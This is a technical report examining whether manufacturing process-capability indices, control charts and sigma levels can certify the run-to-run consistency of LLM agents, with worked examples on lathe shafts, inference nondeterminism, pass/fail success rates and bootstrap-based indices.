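# Can Process-Capability Indices and Sigma Levels Certify the Run-to-Run Consistency of LLM Agents?

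## Capability indices, control charts and repeated agent runs: the basic terms

Process capability measures how well a process keeps its output within the limits a customer accepts. Manufacturers express it as a capability index, the ratio of the width of those limits to the natural spread of the output. A buyer who requires an index of at least 1.33 is in effect asking the supplier for assurance about future parts.

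Some researchers now apply capability indices to artificial intelligence. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) sets specification limits for a credit card fraud detector and for a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms, and applies an adapted capability index to both. LLM agents, which are language models that act through software tools, are a harder case because the same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Whether an index can certify their consistency depends on the assumptions behind its use in factories.

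### A process, its spread and its limits

A process is any repeated activity whose output someone measures. JMP's *Process Capability*, a guide from a statistical software maker, defines the term broadly enough that the measurement can be a length, a chemical property or a rate.

A lathe turns steel shafts with a nominal diameter of 20 mm, and no two come out exactly alike. The mean is their average diameter. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how widely the diameters scatter and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the mean is 20.000 mm and σ is 0.015 mm. If the diameters follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve, 99.73% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

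The customer has to fit the shaft into a bearing and accepts anything from 19.94 mm, the lower specification limit (LSL), to 20.06 mm, the upper specification limit (USL). These limits depend on how the part will be used, not on the lathe. Some characteristics have only one limit; an impurity, for example, has a maximum but no minimum.

### Usual causes, special causes and the control chart

Some causes of the scatter are always present, such as small differences in the steel, the temperature of the shop or the vibration of the machine. Quality engineers call these common causes. A special cause is a specific and often unexpected fault, such as a chipped cutting tool or a delivery of the wrong steel. Once engineers have removed the special causes and kept them from coming back, only the variation from common causes remains. The standards body ASTM calls this a state of statistical control,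 and its standard E2281 on capability indices describes capability by how the process behaves in that state.

A control chart is used to tell whether a process is in that state. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. It plots measurements in time order around a centre line at the process mean, with upper and lower control limits three standard deviations above and below that line. On a chart of single shafts, the control limits would be 19.955 and 20.045 mm.

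Control limits are usually set three standard deviations from the mean. If the diameters are normal and nothing has changed, a point lands above the upper limit with probability 0.00135 and outside either limit with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 points. Tighter limits would catch real changes sooner but would also send engineers looking for faults that do not exist. Shewhart found that a multiple of three strikes a reasonable balance, as JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* explains. *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the resulting error rate arbitrary. The rate also changes when the data are not normal. For a count of rare events that averages 0.8 per sample, the chance of a false alarm on the upper side is about 0.009 instead of 0.00135.

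Points inside the limits can also signal a change. For example, if 25 points in a row fall above the centre line and the next five fall below it, the process has probably changed.

Control limits are easy to confuse with specification limits. A shaft of 20.05 mm meets the customer's specification but still falls outside the control limits, because this lathe rarely produces one that size. A process can also be in statistical control and keep producing scrap, if its usual spread is wider than the customer can accept.

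### Cp and Cpk

The capability indices put the customer's limits and the spread of the process into one number. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* has the standard definitions:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min(USL − mean, mean − LSL) / 3σ

The 6σ in Cp is the natural width of the process, from three standard deviations below the mean to three above. For the shafts, Cp is 0.12 / 0.09, or 1.33. Cpk divides the distance from the mean to the nearer limit by 3σ. When the mean is midway between the limits, that distance is 0.06 mm, so Cpk is 0.06 / 0.045, which is also 1.33.

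Now suppose the operator sets the lathe 0.015 mm too high. The spread and the limits are the same, so Cp is still 1.33. But the mean is only 0.045 mm from the upper limit, so Cpk drops to 1.00. In each case, the expected share of defective parts is the area under the normal curve beyond the limits.

| Mean diameter | Cp | Cpk | Too large, per million | Too small, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
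| 20.000 mm | 1.33 | 1.33 | 32 | 32 |
| 20.015 mm | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1,350 | 0.3 |
| 20.030 mm | 1.33 | 0.67 | 22,750 | under 0.01 |

An error of 0.015 mm in the setting multiplies the scrap by about twenty but does not change Cp, which is why customers usually ask for Cpk. According to JMP, a process with a Cpk above 1 is considered capable, though many organisations require 1.33 to leave a margin. This report also uses two related measures. The performance index Ppk has the same formula as Cpk but uses a σ calculated from all the data over a long period. The sigma level expresses a failure rate as a distance on the normal curve.

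JMP's *Process Capability for a Stable Process* (2021) analyzes 104 readings of a gap, taken from a process that its control chart shows to be stable. The distribution is roughly normal but centered too high. Cp is 1.264 but Cpk is only 0.966, with about 1,869 parts per million expected above the upper limit and 1.4 below the lower. Even with 104 readings, the estimate of Cpk is quite uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.805 to 1.128, which on the normal curve corresponds to a range from roughly 7,900 down to 360 parts per million above the upper limit.

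NIST suggests that about 50 independent values are "large enough" for most index estimates, but later on the same page it recommends at least 100 for a capability study. Independence matters as much as the number of values, since fifty measurements of one shaft would show almost nothing about how much the lathe's output varies.

Converting an index to a defect rate also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. For non-normal data, NIST suggests either transforming the data or replacing 6σ with the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles. Estimating those percentiles takes a lot of data, because only about one reading in 740 falls beyond each.

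### Agents, runs and configurations

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An agent runs such a model in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this loop using a customer-support agent that has to settle a refund dispute. The surrounding software assembles a context from the customer's request, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and the list of available tools. The model then writes an output, which the software interprets as an action, such as a lookup in the order database, and carries out. The tool's result goes into the next context, and the loop repeats until the agent stops.

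The loop can run for a long time. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email, and shop.

A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task, from a fresh start. A configuration is everything that fixes how the agent behaves: the model snapshot, settings, prompt, tools, memory and serving system (the hardware and software that compute the model's output). For example, *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on operations research problems, ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro inside the coding tool Claude Code three times on the same task set, with the same tools and execution protocol, to measure how much results vary.

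In the factory analogy, the configuration is the lathe at a given setting and a run is one shaft. It is less obvious what corresponds to the shaft's diameter. It could be the time a run takes, its cost, the size of the refund, or whether the agent got the task right.

Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of one configuration on one task give the same result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately consider whether runs agree in outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money. Two runs can reach the same refund decision but take different actions and use different amounts of time and money.

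### Why two runs of one configuration differ

The most familiar reason runs differ is sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent looks up the order with probability 64%, escalates the case with 20%, asks a clarifying question with 14% and denies the request with 2%. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely options. Halving the temperature raises the probability of a lookup to 87%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

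Setting the temperature to zero usually doesn't make every run identical, because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. A busy server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order. If two tokens are nearly tied, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by asking a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With arithmetic routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a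 smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that the ordinary server finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in the open-source serving software SGLang. However, customers who rent a model over the internet generally cannot choose which arithmetic routines the provider uses.

Runs can also differ because of the tools an agent uses, for example when a web page changes, a database gains a row, or a service times out. No model setting prevents this. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that testers freeze the environment or replay recorded tool outputs when they want to repeat a run exactly.

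Tool answers can also vary randomly between runs or change over time. A timeout that affects one request in fifty is random variation, much like the vibration of the lathe. A refund policy that the company rewrote over the weekend is a change over time, and it affects every run after the weekend. A hundred runs on the Friday afternoon before the rewrite would measure the timeouts quite well but would not reveal the new policy.

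Small differences between an agent's runs can grow large, since each action shapes the context for the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each with two sets of surrounding software and two temperature settings. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between each combination's best and worst passes. Results also varied between passes at temperature zero.

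In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The wording split at the 94th, with the model planning to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it looked through the whole directory and succeeded. The three models date from 2025, so the spread may well differ in size for newer agents, but the mechanism does not depend on any particular model.

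### The argument for a certificate

Aircraft systems must meet set reliability targets before they enter service, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with reliability thresholds that inform decisions about deployment. A capability index looks like a ready-made threshold. For it to work as a certificate of an agent's consistency, five things have to be true, and the sections below test each of them in turn:

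1. The agent's result has a tolerance, and someone can measure the result against it.
2. The index expresses consistency between runs.
3. The available runs support the number claimed.
4. The process stays as it was at the time of measurement.
5. Someone would notice a change.

If all five hold, a customer can use the index as a forecast and expect future runs to meet the tolerance about as often as the measured runs did.

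Shafts meet premise 1 because a micrometer can measure their diameter and the drawing sets two limits on it. They meet premise 2 because every shaft is an attempt at the same diameter, so σ measures the scatter between shafts. An agent, however, meets many different tasks, and the Princeton comment points out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time.

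Premise 3 concerns sample size, and the 104 gap readings show how much uncertainty even a reasonably large sample can leave. Premise 4 extends the certificate from the shafts in the sample to those in next month's delivery. Premise 5 covers the case where premise 4 stops being true after the customer has signed. In a factory, a control chart detects such changes. An agent's customer would need an equivalent, possibly for a model that runs on somebody else's servers.

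## Statistical control: why a capability index presupposes a stable process

A factory computes Cpk from parts it has already made, but the customer uses it to judge parts not yet made. That use is justified only if the process keeps behaving as it did while it was being measured. Steiner, Abraham and MacKay likewise write in *Understanding Process Capability Indices* that people read an index as a sign of future performance when the process is stable or predictable.

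### Finished lots and future output

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference* (1942), distinguished predictions about a product that already exists from predictions about one that may not exist yet, where the evidence has to come from other output of the same or a similar process. He later distinguished enumerative from analytic studies. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) defines an enumerative study as one that estimates how many units of an existing collection belong to some class, so that someone can act on that collection. For example, a buyer might assay samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. An analytic study supports a decision about the process that produced the collection, such as whether to run a machine faster, in order to improve later output.

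Deming tells them apart by asking whether examining every unit would answer the question. A complete assay of the ore would establish what the shipload is worth, apart from errors in the assay, but a complete inspection of last week's production would not establish how next week's will turn out. He applies this test to a textbook exercise that compares the burning times of nineteen chutes from two batches. Measuring burning time destroys the chutes, so only the processes that will make more of them still matter.

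Agent runs resemble the chutes because a run is over by the time anyone measures it, whereas an inspector can sort a batch of shafts before it ships. An auditor who checks a sample of the refunds an agent settled last month has an enumerative problem and can reduce the sampling error by checking more of them. The customer who would want a certificate has an analytic problem, because they are deciding whether to let the agent settle next month's refunds.

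Deming argued that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because nobody has data on future conditions. A confidence interval for Cpk accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that the process will change next month, however many parts were measured. Deming quotes a letter in which an airline promised 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before its new aircraft entered service, and he asks how past tests could cover all future conditions.

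People do extrapolate successfully, but only with knowledge of the process. Deming worked with a railway that hauled iron ore pellets. Two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants found the result useful because they were confident that about the same correlation would hold in the following years. They were confident because they knew how the railway loaded its trains, and statistical theory could not have given them that confidence.

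Walter Shewhart's control chart provides the part of the evidence for a stable process that data can provide. Textbook statistics usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, but Shewhart said in 1944 that control methods begin by assuming no such "statistical universe" exists (quoted in Quality Digest). On this view, an engineer may treat a process as having one mean and one σ only once it is in statistical control. Wheeler's *More Capability Confusion* (2017) calls predictable operation an achievement and holds that the mean, standard deviation and capability of a process are not well defined without it. Deming's 1972 report to the management of a large company said that there is "no process, no capability" outside statistical control.

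A control chart with no out-of-control signals shows only that the process was stable in the past. Steiner and colleagues expect a stable process to stay stable provided that no major changes occur. Whether that condition holds depends on who can change the process. A factory usually controls its own lathe, but the customer of an agent often doesn't control the model. A later section covers the evidence that model behaviour changes over time.

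### Cpk and Ppk

When the mean of a process moves, the measured spread depends on how long someone collects data. Parts made within a few minutes differ only a little, but parts made over a month vary more because an operator has reset the machine or a new batch of steel has arrived.

Engineers therefore estimate σ in two ways from subgroups, which are small groups of consecutive parts measured at intervals. The within-subgroup σ uses only the differences inside each subgroup, while the overall σ is the ordinary standard deviation of all the measurements. *Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes the convention that Cp and Cpk use the within-subgroup σ and express the short-term capability of a stable process. The performance indices, Pp and Ppk, put the overall σ into the same two formulas.

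Steiner and colleagues compare Cpk and Ppk on 100 output shaft diameters, in 25 subgroups of four. The specification limits are 25 microns above and below nominal, and the average diameter is 0.74 microns above nominal. The average range within a subgroup is 9.76 microns. Dividing by 2.059, a standard constant for groups of four, gives a within-subgroup σ of 4.74, while the overall σ is 6.11. Cpk is therefore 1.71 and Ppk is 1.32. The control chart shows one subgroup with an average of 12.5, well above the rest.

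Lowering every value in the high subgroup by 12.5 and raising every value in two early subgroups by 6.25 leaves the overall average and all the ranges unchanged. After this edit, the chart shows a stable process and Ppk rises to 1.48. Cpk stays at 1.71 because shifting a whole subgroup doesn't change the differences inside it.

Steiner and colleagues conclude that suppliers should always report Ppk, because the customer receives all of the variation, whatever its source. JMP's *Process Capability for an Unstable Process* (2021) is more cautious about both Cpk and Ppk. Its example uses coating weights with limits of 16 and 24. Cpk is 1.142, Ppk is 0.814, and the control chart shows special causes. JMP treats the Cpk as a forecast of what the process could achieve if it were made stable, and considers even estimates from the overall σ questionable because the process is not predictable. The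 positions are compatible, because Ppk describes the measured period more fairly than Cpk, but it cannot forecast later output if the process is unstable.

The ratio of the overall σ to the within-subgroup σ, which JMP calls a stability index, gives a quick check of stability. It was 0.98 for the stable gap readings in the previous section and is about 1.4 for the coating data.

### A process with two means

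Suppose the customer accepts values from −4 to +4 and the process has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1. Cpk is then 4/3, or 1.33, and about 63 parts per million fall outside the limits.

Now suppose the mean is 0 in half the weeks and +2 in the other half, while σ within each week stays at 1. The overall mean is 1. The overall variance is the variance within weeks (1) plus the variance of the weekly means (1), or 2. The overall σ is √2, about 1.41, so Ppk is 3 / (3 × 1.41), or 0.71.

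| Calculation | Index | Defects per million on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cpk in a week with mean 0 | 1.33 | 63 |
| Cpk in a week with mean +2 | 0.67 | 22,750 |
| Cpk with the overall mean and the σ within weeks | 1.00 | 1,350 |
| Ppk | 0.71 | 17,150 |
| True average over all weeks | none | 11,400 |

The pooled Cpk understates the defect rate about eightfold, while Ppk overstates it by half because the real distribution has thinner tails than a normal curve with the same σ. No actual week has the true average rate of 1.1%. The customer receives 63 bad parts per million in one week and 22,750 in another.

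The average also depends on the process continuing to spend equal time at the two settings. If the mean stays at +2 for all of the next quarter, the defect rate doubles to 2.3%. If it moves to +3, where it has never been, the rate is about 16%. The data give no probability for either event.

If the mean instead jumps between 0 and +2 at random for each part, with equal probability, the histogram of all the parts is the same, and so is Ppk. But every week now contains both settings in nearly equal numbers, so the weekly defect rate stays close to 1.1% and a customer can plan around it. This process varies at random without changing over time. For an agent, the random switching would correspond to a provider that sends each request at random to one of two model versions, and the weekly shift to a provider that moves all its traffic from one version to the other at the weekend.

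No calculation from the mean and the variance can tell these processes apart. Deming points out that swapping any two observations leaves both quantities unchanged, so reporting only them discards the order of the data. He recommends plotting the data in sequence before computing anything. The process with weekly shifts has a histogram with a single, slightly flattened hump, and a sample of a hundred parts would usually pass a normality test. But on a control chart of subgroups of four, with limits based on the σ within weeks, about one point in six would fall outside the limits, compared with one in 370 for a stable process.

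### Drifting, autocorrelated and non-normal processes

Some processes are never stable. A cutting tool, for example, wears with every part, so the diameters drift until someone replaces the tool, and no shop can remove this special cause. On a strict reading, such a process has no capability, even though a shop that replaces its tools early enough may never make a bad part.

Cpk and Ppk both misjudge such a process. If the limits are still ±4, σ at any moment is 0.5, and wear moves the mean steadily from −2 to +2 before each tool change, then the overall σ is 1.26 and Ppk is 1.06. A normal curve with that overall σ gives about 1,500 defects per million, but the actual rate is about 2 per million. Cpk, calculated with σ at 0.5 and the overall mean of 0, is 2.67, which corresponds to practically no defects.

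In 1991 Spiring proposed treating capability as dynamic, so that the index changes as the tool ages. In the example it would start at 1.33, rise to 2.67 halfway through the tool's life and fall back to 1.33 at the end. *Tool replacement policy for one-sided processes with low fraction defective* builds on this approach and uses a one-sided index, recalculated as the tool wears, to find when the shop should change the tool. Steiner and colleagues suggest plotting the index itself from one reporting period to the next. If past values form a stable pattern, they give some basis for predicting the next one. The car industry's QS-9000 standard had a separate rule for "chronically unstable" processes with a predictable pattern, which Steiner and colleagues think may refer to tool wear.

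All of these methods need samples from the whole cycle. Steiner and colleagues describe a process that makes bad parts at the end of each tool's life. An engineer who measured five parts just after every tool change would probably get a stable chart and a high Ppk but miss the bad parts. An agent that accumulates notes in its memory between resets might degrade in a similar way, and a test that always began just after a reset would miss the decline. A vendor's model update is harder to deal with because it follows no cycle that the customer could sample.

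A different difficulty is autocorrelation, in which each reading resembles the one before it. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) traces this to fast sampling. If a sensor takes its next reading before a disturbance has died away, the same disturbance affects both readings. Automatic sensors make autocorrelation common. A usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and chart only the prediction errors, but these errors are harder to interpret than the original measurements.

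Correlation between neighbouring readings can greatly inflate a capability index. If the correlation is 0.75, an engineer who estimates σ from the differences between neighbours gets half the true value, and an index that should be 1.00 comes out at 2.00. This happens even if the process never changes, so a gap between Cpk and Ppk doesn't prove that the mean has shifted. If the correlation decays geometrically with distance, a hundred such readings estimate the mean only about as well as 14 independent ones. Agent runs that start fresh avoid the most direct form of this problem, but runs launched in the same minute can all hit the same overloaded server, so it helps to spread them over several days.

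More new indices have been proposed for non-normal output than for any other problem. Saha and Maiti (2015), in *Trends and Practices in Process Capability Studies*, accept statistical control as a reasonable precondition, provided it means only that the quality level does not change irregularly. They see no reason why a good industrial process should produce a normal distribution for every characteristic. The alternatives they review include Clements's influential 1989 percentile method, which NIST also suggests. Jiang and Yang build this method into a workflow in which the engineer looks for outliers and tests for normality. If the data fail the test, the engineer fits several other distributions and takes the percentiles from the best. They warn that even the best-fitting distribution may fit badly.

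Other indices start from the defect rate and need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Saha and Maiti describe one by Borges and Ho:

C = (1/3) Φ⁻¹(1 − π/2)

Here π is the fraction of defective parts and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the normal curve. The result is the Cp of a centred normal process with the same defect rate. For the process with two means, C is 0.84. A simpler index, by Yeh and Bhattacharya, is the defect rate that the customer tolerates divided by the actual one. Both indices work for pass or fail results, which makes them better candidates for agents than Cpk.

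They still require a stable process. Borges and Ho define π as the defect rate of a process in control. The value of 0.84 is correct for the measured weeks, but it cannot be used to predict whether the mean will be at 0 or at +2 next week.

### Should anyone use the indices?

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether industry should use capability indices at all. Pignatiello and Ramberg titled a conference paper "Process capability indices: Just say no!", and the Pyzdek Institute's *It's time to ditch process capability indices* cites it with approval. The Pyzdek article complains, among other things, that some suppliers keep a study too short for special causes to show up, and that a poor index doesn't show whether to reduce the spread, move the mean or question the limits. It adds that for a stable, roughly normal process, an estimated yield (the share of good parts) would give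 the same information in a form that more people understand.

*On some subtle misconceptions about process capability indices* criticises the indices for having no consistent relation to defect levels. For example, a Cpk of 1.00 can mean 2,700 defects per million if the process is centred, or 1,350 if it is so far off-centre that only one limit matters.

Wheeler (1997) illustrated the sampling error in Cpk with 500 values from a bead board, a device in which beads fall through rows of pins. The board's settings stayed the same throughout. With specification limits of 3 and 17, the Cpk from all the values was 1.30. Wheeler then split the data into ten blocks of 50 and got values between 1.09 and 1.52. A customer who insisted on 1.33 would have accepted five of the blocks and refused the other five, although the process had not changed. By his calculation, a single Cpk from 50 values would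 have to fall below 0.88 or rise above 1.72 before it indicated a change. Charting Cpk values is also an unreliable way to monitor the process, because the process can go out of control while the chart looks normal.

Barnett (1990) called industry's attachment to the indices an obsession and noted that people rarely check confidence intervals for the spread. An estimated σ of 1.2 from ten values is compatible with a true σ anywhere from 0.83 to 2.19. Like Wheeler, Balestracci has no use for the indices, and in *Call Me Old Fashioned* he says he prefers a plot of the data over time.

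The defenders mostly make modest claims. Porter (1990), in *Process Capability Measurement*, concedes that the indices have problems but prefers them to many other measures of a supplier's performance. In 1992 Pearn, Kotz and Johnson offered help with interpretation to anyone "(unfortunately) required to use them", and wanted the indices read mainly as indicators of the expected share of bad parts. In 2002 Kotz and Johnson surveyed some 170 publications from 1992 to 2000, and the *Journal of Quality Technology* printed the survey with responses, including *Discussion* by Spiring, Cheng and colleagues (2002). The argument continues in *Process capability indices* (2025), which calls the indices a very valuable summary but warns that they mislead people who look only at the point estimate and ignore the sampling and assumptions behind it.

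Much of the criticism concerns bad practice, and a careful supplier could answer it with a control chart, a histogram and a confidence interval. The complaint about unstable processes is more serious, but it isn't specific to capability indices. Oleg Janke, a reader of the Pyzdek Institute article, asked in a comment whether a yield also loses its value when the process is unstable. It does lose its value as a forecast, and a buyer of agents who rejects Cpk and asks for a plain success rate has the same problem. A success rate doesn't assume a normal distribution, but one measured before a change of model is still a poor guide to later runs.

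## Tolerances for agent results: measured quantities, pass or fail, and the error of the judge

A buyer of agents has to choose which number to judge them by, whereas a buyer of shafts already knows which measurement to compare with the drawing. Premise 1 requires a tolerance for the chosen number and a way to measure the result against it.

*Process capability* (Michel Baudin, 2021) distinguishes the true characteristics that a customer wants from the substitute characteristics that someone can measure. A baker can't measure a cake's taste but can measure its diameter and sugar content. A cake outside the limits for these is unacceptable, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that it tastes good. An agent's duration and cost are also substitutes, since an agent can settle a refund in ten seconds for two cents and still pay the wrong customer.

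### Measured quantities

Time, cost and tool calls usually have an upper limit and no lower one. Jiang and Yang give Cpk for that case as (USL − mean) / 3σ, where USL is the upper limit. If a customer accepts runs of up to 60 seconds, and the agent averages 30 seconds with a σ of 8, Cpk is 30/24, or 1.25. If run times are normally distributed, about 88 runs per million will exceed the limit.

Durations rarely follow a normal curve, because they cannot fall below zero and a few runs take very long. If the logarithms of the durations are normal, and the durations have the same mean and σ in seconds as before, about 2,750 runs per million exceed the limit, some thirty times as many as under a normal curve. Computing the index from the logarithms of the durations and the limit gives 0.93.

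Real delays can be more extreme than that. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, had 14 language models classify financial news. The models they reached over the internet had median response times of five to six seconds, but the slowest answer took 145 seconds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 336 seconds from Command R+. Some of the delay came from the researchers' software, which waited 30 seconds before repeating a failed request.

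One such value can make an index misleading. If 99 answers average 5.5 seconds with a σ of 1 second, and the limit is 30 seconds, Cpk is 8.2. One more answer of 145 seconds raises σ to 14 seconds and lowers Cpk to 0.55, which on the normal curve corresponds to about 5% of answers over the limit, although the actual share is 1%. Taking logarithms doesn't help much here, because the slow answer comes from a different mechanism, a retry, and not from the tail of the ordinary response times. Counting the late answers gives the right share for the sample without assuming a distribution, but it also turns the duration into a pass-or-fail result.

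Tool calls come in whole numbers. If an agent makes 4 calls on average with a σ of 2, and the customer allows 10, Cpk is 1.00 and the normal curve gives 1,350 runs per million over the limit. A Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, has the same mean and σ but gives about 2,840. Writing the limit as 10.9 calls instead of 10 raises Cpk to 1.15, although it allows exactly the same runs. And if the software stops the agent after ten calls, every run meets the tolerance, including those cut off before the agent had finished.

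Scores with a maximum also cause problems for Cpk. Suppose nine runs in ten score 100 out of 100 and the tenth scores 50, so the mean is 95 and σ is 15. Whether the lower limit is 80 or 60, 10% of runs fall short. But with a limit of 80, Cpk is 0.33 and the normal curve predicts that 16% will fall short, while with a limit of 60, Cpk is 0.78 and the prediction is 1%.

Money looks like the closest match to a shaft, although software that follows a refund policy tends to get the amount exactly right or badly wrong. A tester can record the difference between the refund paid and the refund due, and a customer might tolerate an error of one dollar either way. If 98 of 100 refunds are exact and the other two are 40 dollars too high, Cpk for those limits is 0.01, and the normal curve puts 86% of refunds outside the limits when only 2% actually are.

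Cpk can be used without modification for quantities that vary smoothly around a typical value and stay well away from any natural boundary. An agent's error in forecasting a delivery time or estimating an area from a photograph may meet these conditions, and a histogram of the errors will show whether it does. If the errors are skewed, the remedies in the previous section apply here too.

Customers also tend to care about several quantities at once. Baudin cites a car's automatic transmission case, which has more than 2,000 critical dimensions, each with its own Cpk, and no formula combines these into one. Yields, however, can be multiplied when defects occur independently. If 99% of cars have no paint scratches and 99.5% have no transmission leaks, then 98.5% have neither defect. For an agent, independence is doubtful, because a run in which the model misunderstands the request may be slow,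 expensive and wrong. A tester can avoid assuming independence by counting the runs that meet every requirement.

### Pass or fail

For many tasks, the buyer mainly wants to know whether the agent got it right. Record a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the success rate. The mean of the results is p. Since 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, the mean of the squared results is also p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

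σ² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

σ = √(p(1 − p))

When each run either passes or fails, the success rate alone determines the standard deviation, σ. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a σ of 0.3, so reporting σ as well as the success rate adds no information. This differs from measurements of parts made on a lathe, where the mean and the spread can change separately.

Cpk is meaningless for pass/fail results, although it can be calculated by scoring each failure as 0 and each success as 1. The lower limit must then lie between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5 and a success rate of 99%, Cpk is 0.49 / (3 × 0.0995), or 1.64. That is well above the usual threshold of 1.33 and corresponds on the normal curve to fewer than one defect per million, but the agent fails 10,000 times per million. With a limit of 0.9, Cpk drops to 0.30, although both limits separate the same successes from the same failures.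 Baudin holds that the reasoning behind Cp and Cpk does not apply to go/no-go results, which have no tolerance interval, and uses the yield instead. The Borges and Ho index from the previous section would give this agent 0.86, but that is only its failure rate converted to another scale.

The spread becomes informative again when a tester groups runs into batches. If an agent makes 100 independent runs a day and each succeeds with probability 0.97, the daily success rate has a σ of 1.7 percentage points. If the observed daily rates have a σ of 3 points, then either the probability of success changes from day to day or the runs within a day affect one another, and the average success rate would not show this instability.

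*On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) measures consistency by the spread of single results. Its agents carry out website tests written in plain English, such as clicking on a named link and then checking that a certain word appears. Separate agents check whether the page is ready for the next step, carry out the step, and evaluate the final assertions. Because Salva and Taguelmimt considered it too slow to run every test many times, they measured each agent's success rate on a set of tests with known answers, computed σ from it, and scored the agent's consistency as 1 − 2σ. Since σ is at most 0.5, the factor of two makes the score run from 0 to 1.

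| Success rate | σ | Consistency score, 1 − 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.300 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score. This is defensible if consistency means only that runs agree, and Salva and Taguelmimt say that the high scores of the model Qwen 3 14B showed it was predictable, not that it was correct. But the score adds no information to the success rate, and it doesn't show whether the agent succeeds more or less than half the time. The published figures for Qwen 3 14B confirm the first point. Its accuracies were 98% for readiness, 78% for navigation and 84% for assertions. The formula converts these to standard deviations of 0.140, 0.414 and 0.367, close to the 0.147, 0.410 and 0.363 that the paper lists in a separate table.

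The symmetry also affects the threshold that Salva and Taguelmimt take from Six Sigma, a quality programme from manufacturing. They require performance above the "3-sigma" level, a success rate of 93.32%, at which σ is 0.2496. But their formal propositions restrict only σ, so an agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would satisfy them, with a σ of 0.218. In their experiments they also compared accuracies with the threshold, and only the largest of their eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, passed, with mean accuracies of at least 98%.

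They then checked the estimate by running the tests in batches of 20. The estimated consistency of a test was off by 2% on average for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but by 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B, the weakest of the three. The estimate for Mistral was often too low. One likely reason is that the average success rate doesn't show which tests always fail, a problem covered in the next section.

### A capability index built on a confidence interval

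Albertini and colleagues avoid this σ altogether. Their method has four steps. The developers agree on a specification limit with the customer, draw a test sample that represents real use, compute a confidence interval for the success rate, and turn the result into an index. For a lower limit, the index is

Cpl = (mean − LSL) / (mean − lower end of the confidence interval)

The interval comes from bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the stored test results, with replacement, so some results can repeat and others can be left out. It computes the new sample's success rate and repeats this 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates. Albertini and colleagues call a system with an index below 1 unacceptable and one above 2 excellent. They would consider a system with an index of exactly 1 for non-critical uses, with careful monitoring.

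Their first case is a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms. One model labels each pixel of a photograph as deck or object, and another converts the deck pixels into square metres. An expert worked out a range of acceptable answers for each image by hand, and the customer required the system's estimate to fall within that range on at least 70% of images. It did so on 35 of 42. The failures came from images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the colour of the deck. The bootstrap mean was 0.8340 and the interval ran from 0.7143 to 0.9286, so the index is 0.1340 / 0.1197, or 1.12. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the value is right.) Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the system and advised the company to monitor it.

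In the second case, the customer required the credit card fraud detector to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, a recall of 99.1%. With an interval from 0.9855 to 0.9967, the index is 0.0111 / 0.0056, or 1.98. Both systems are now in production.

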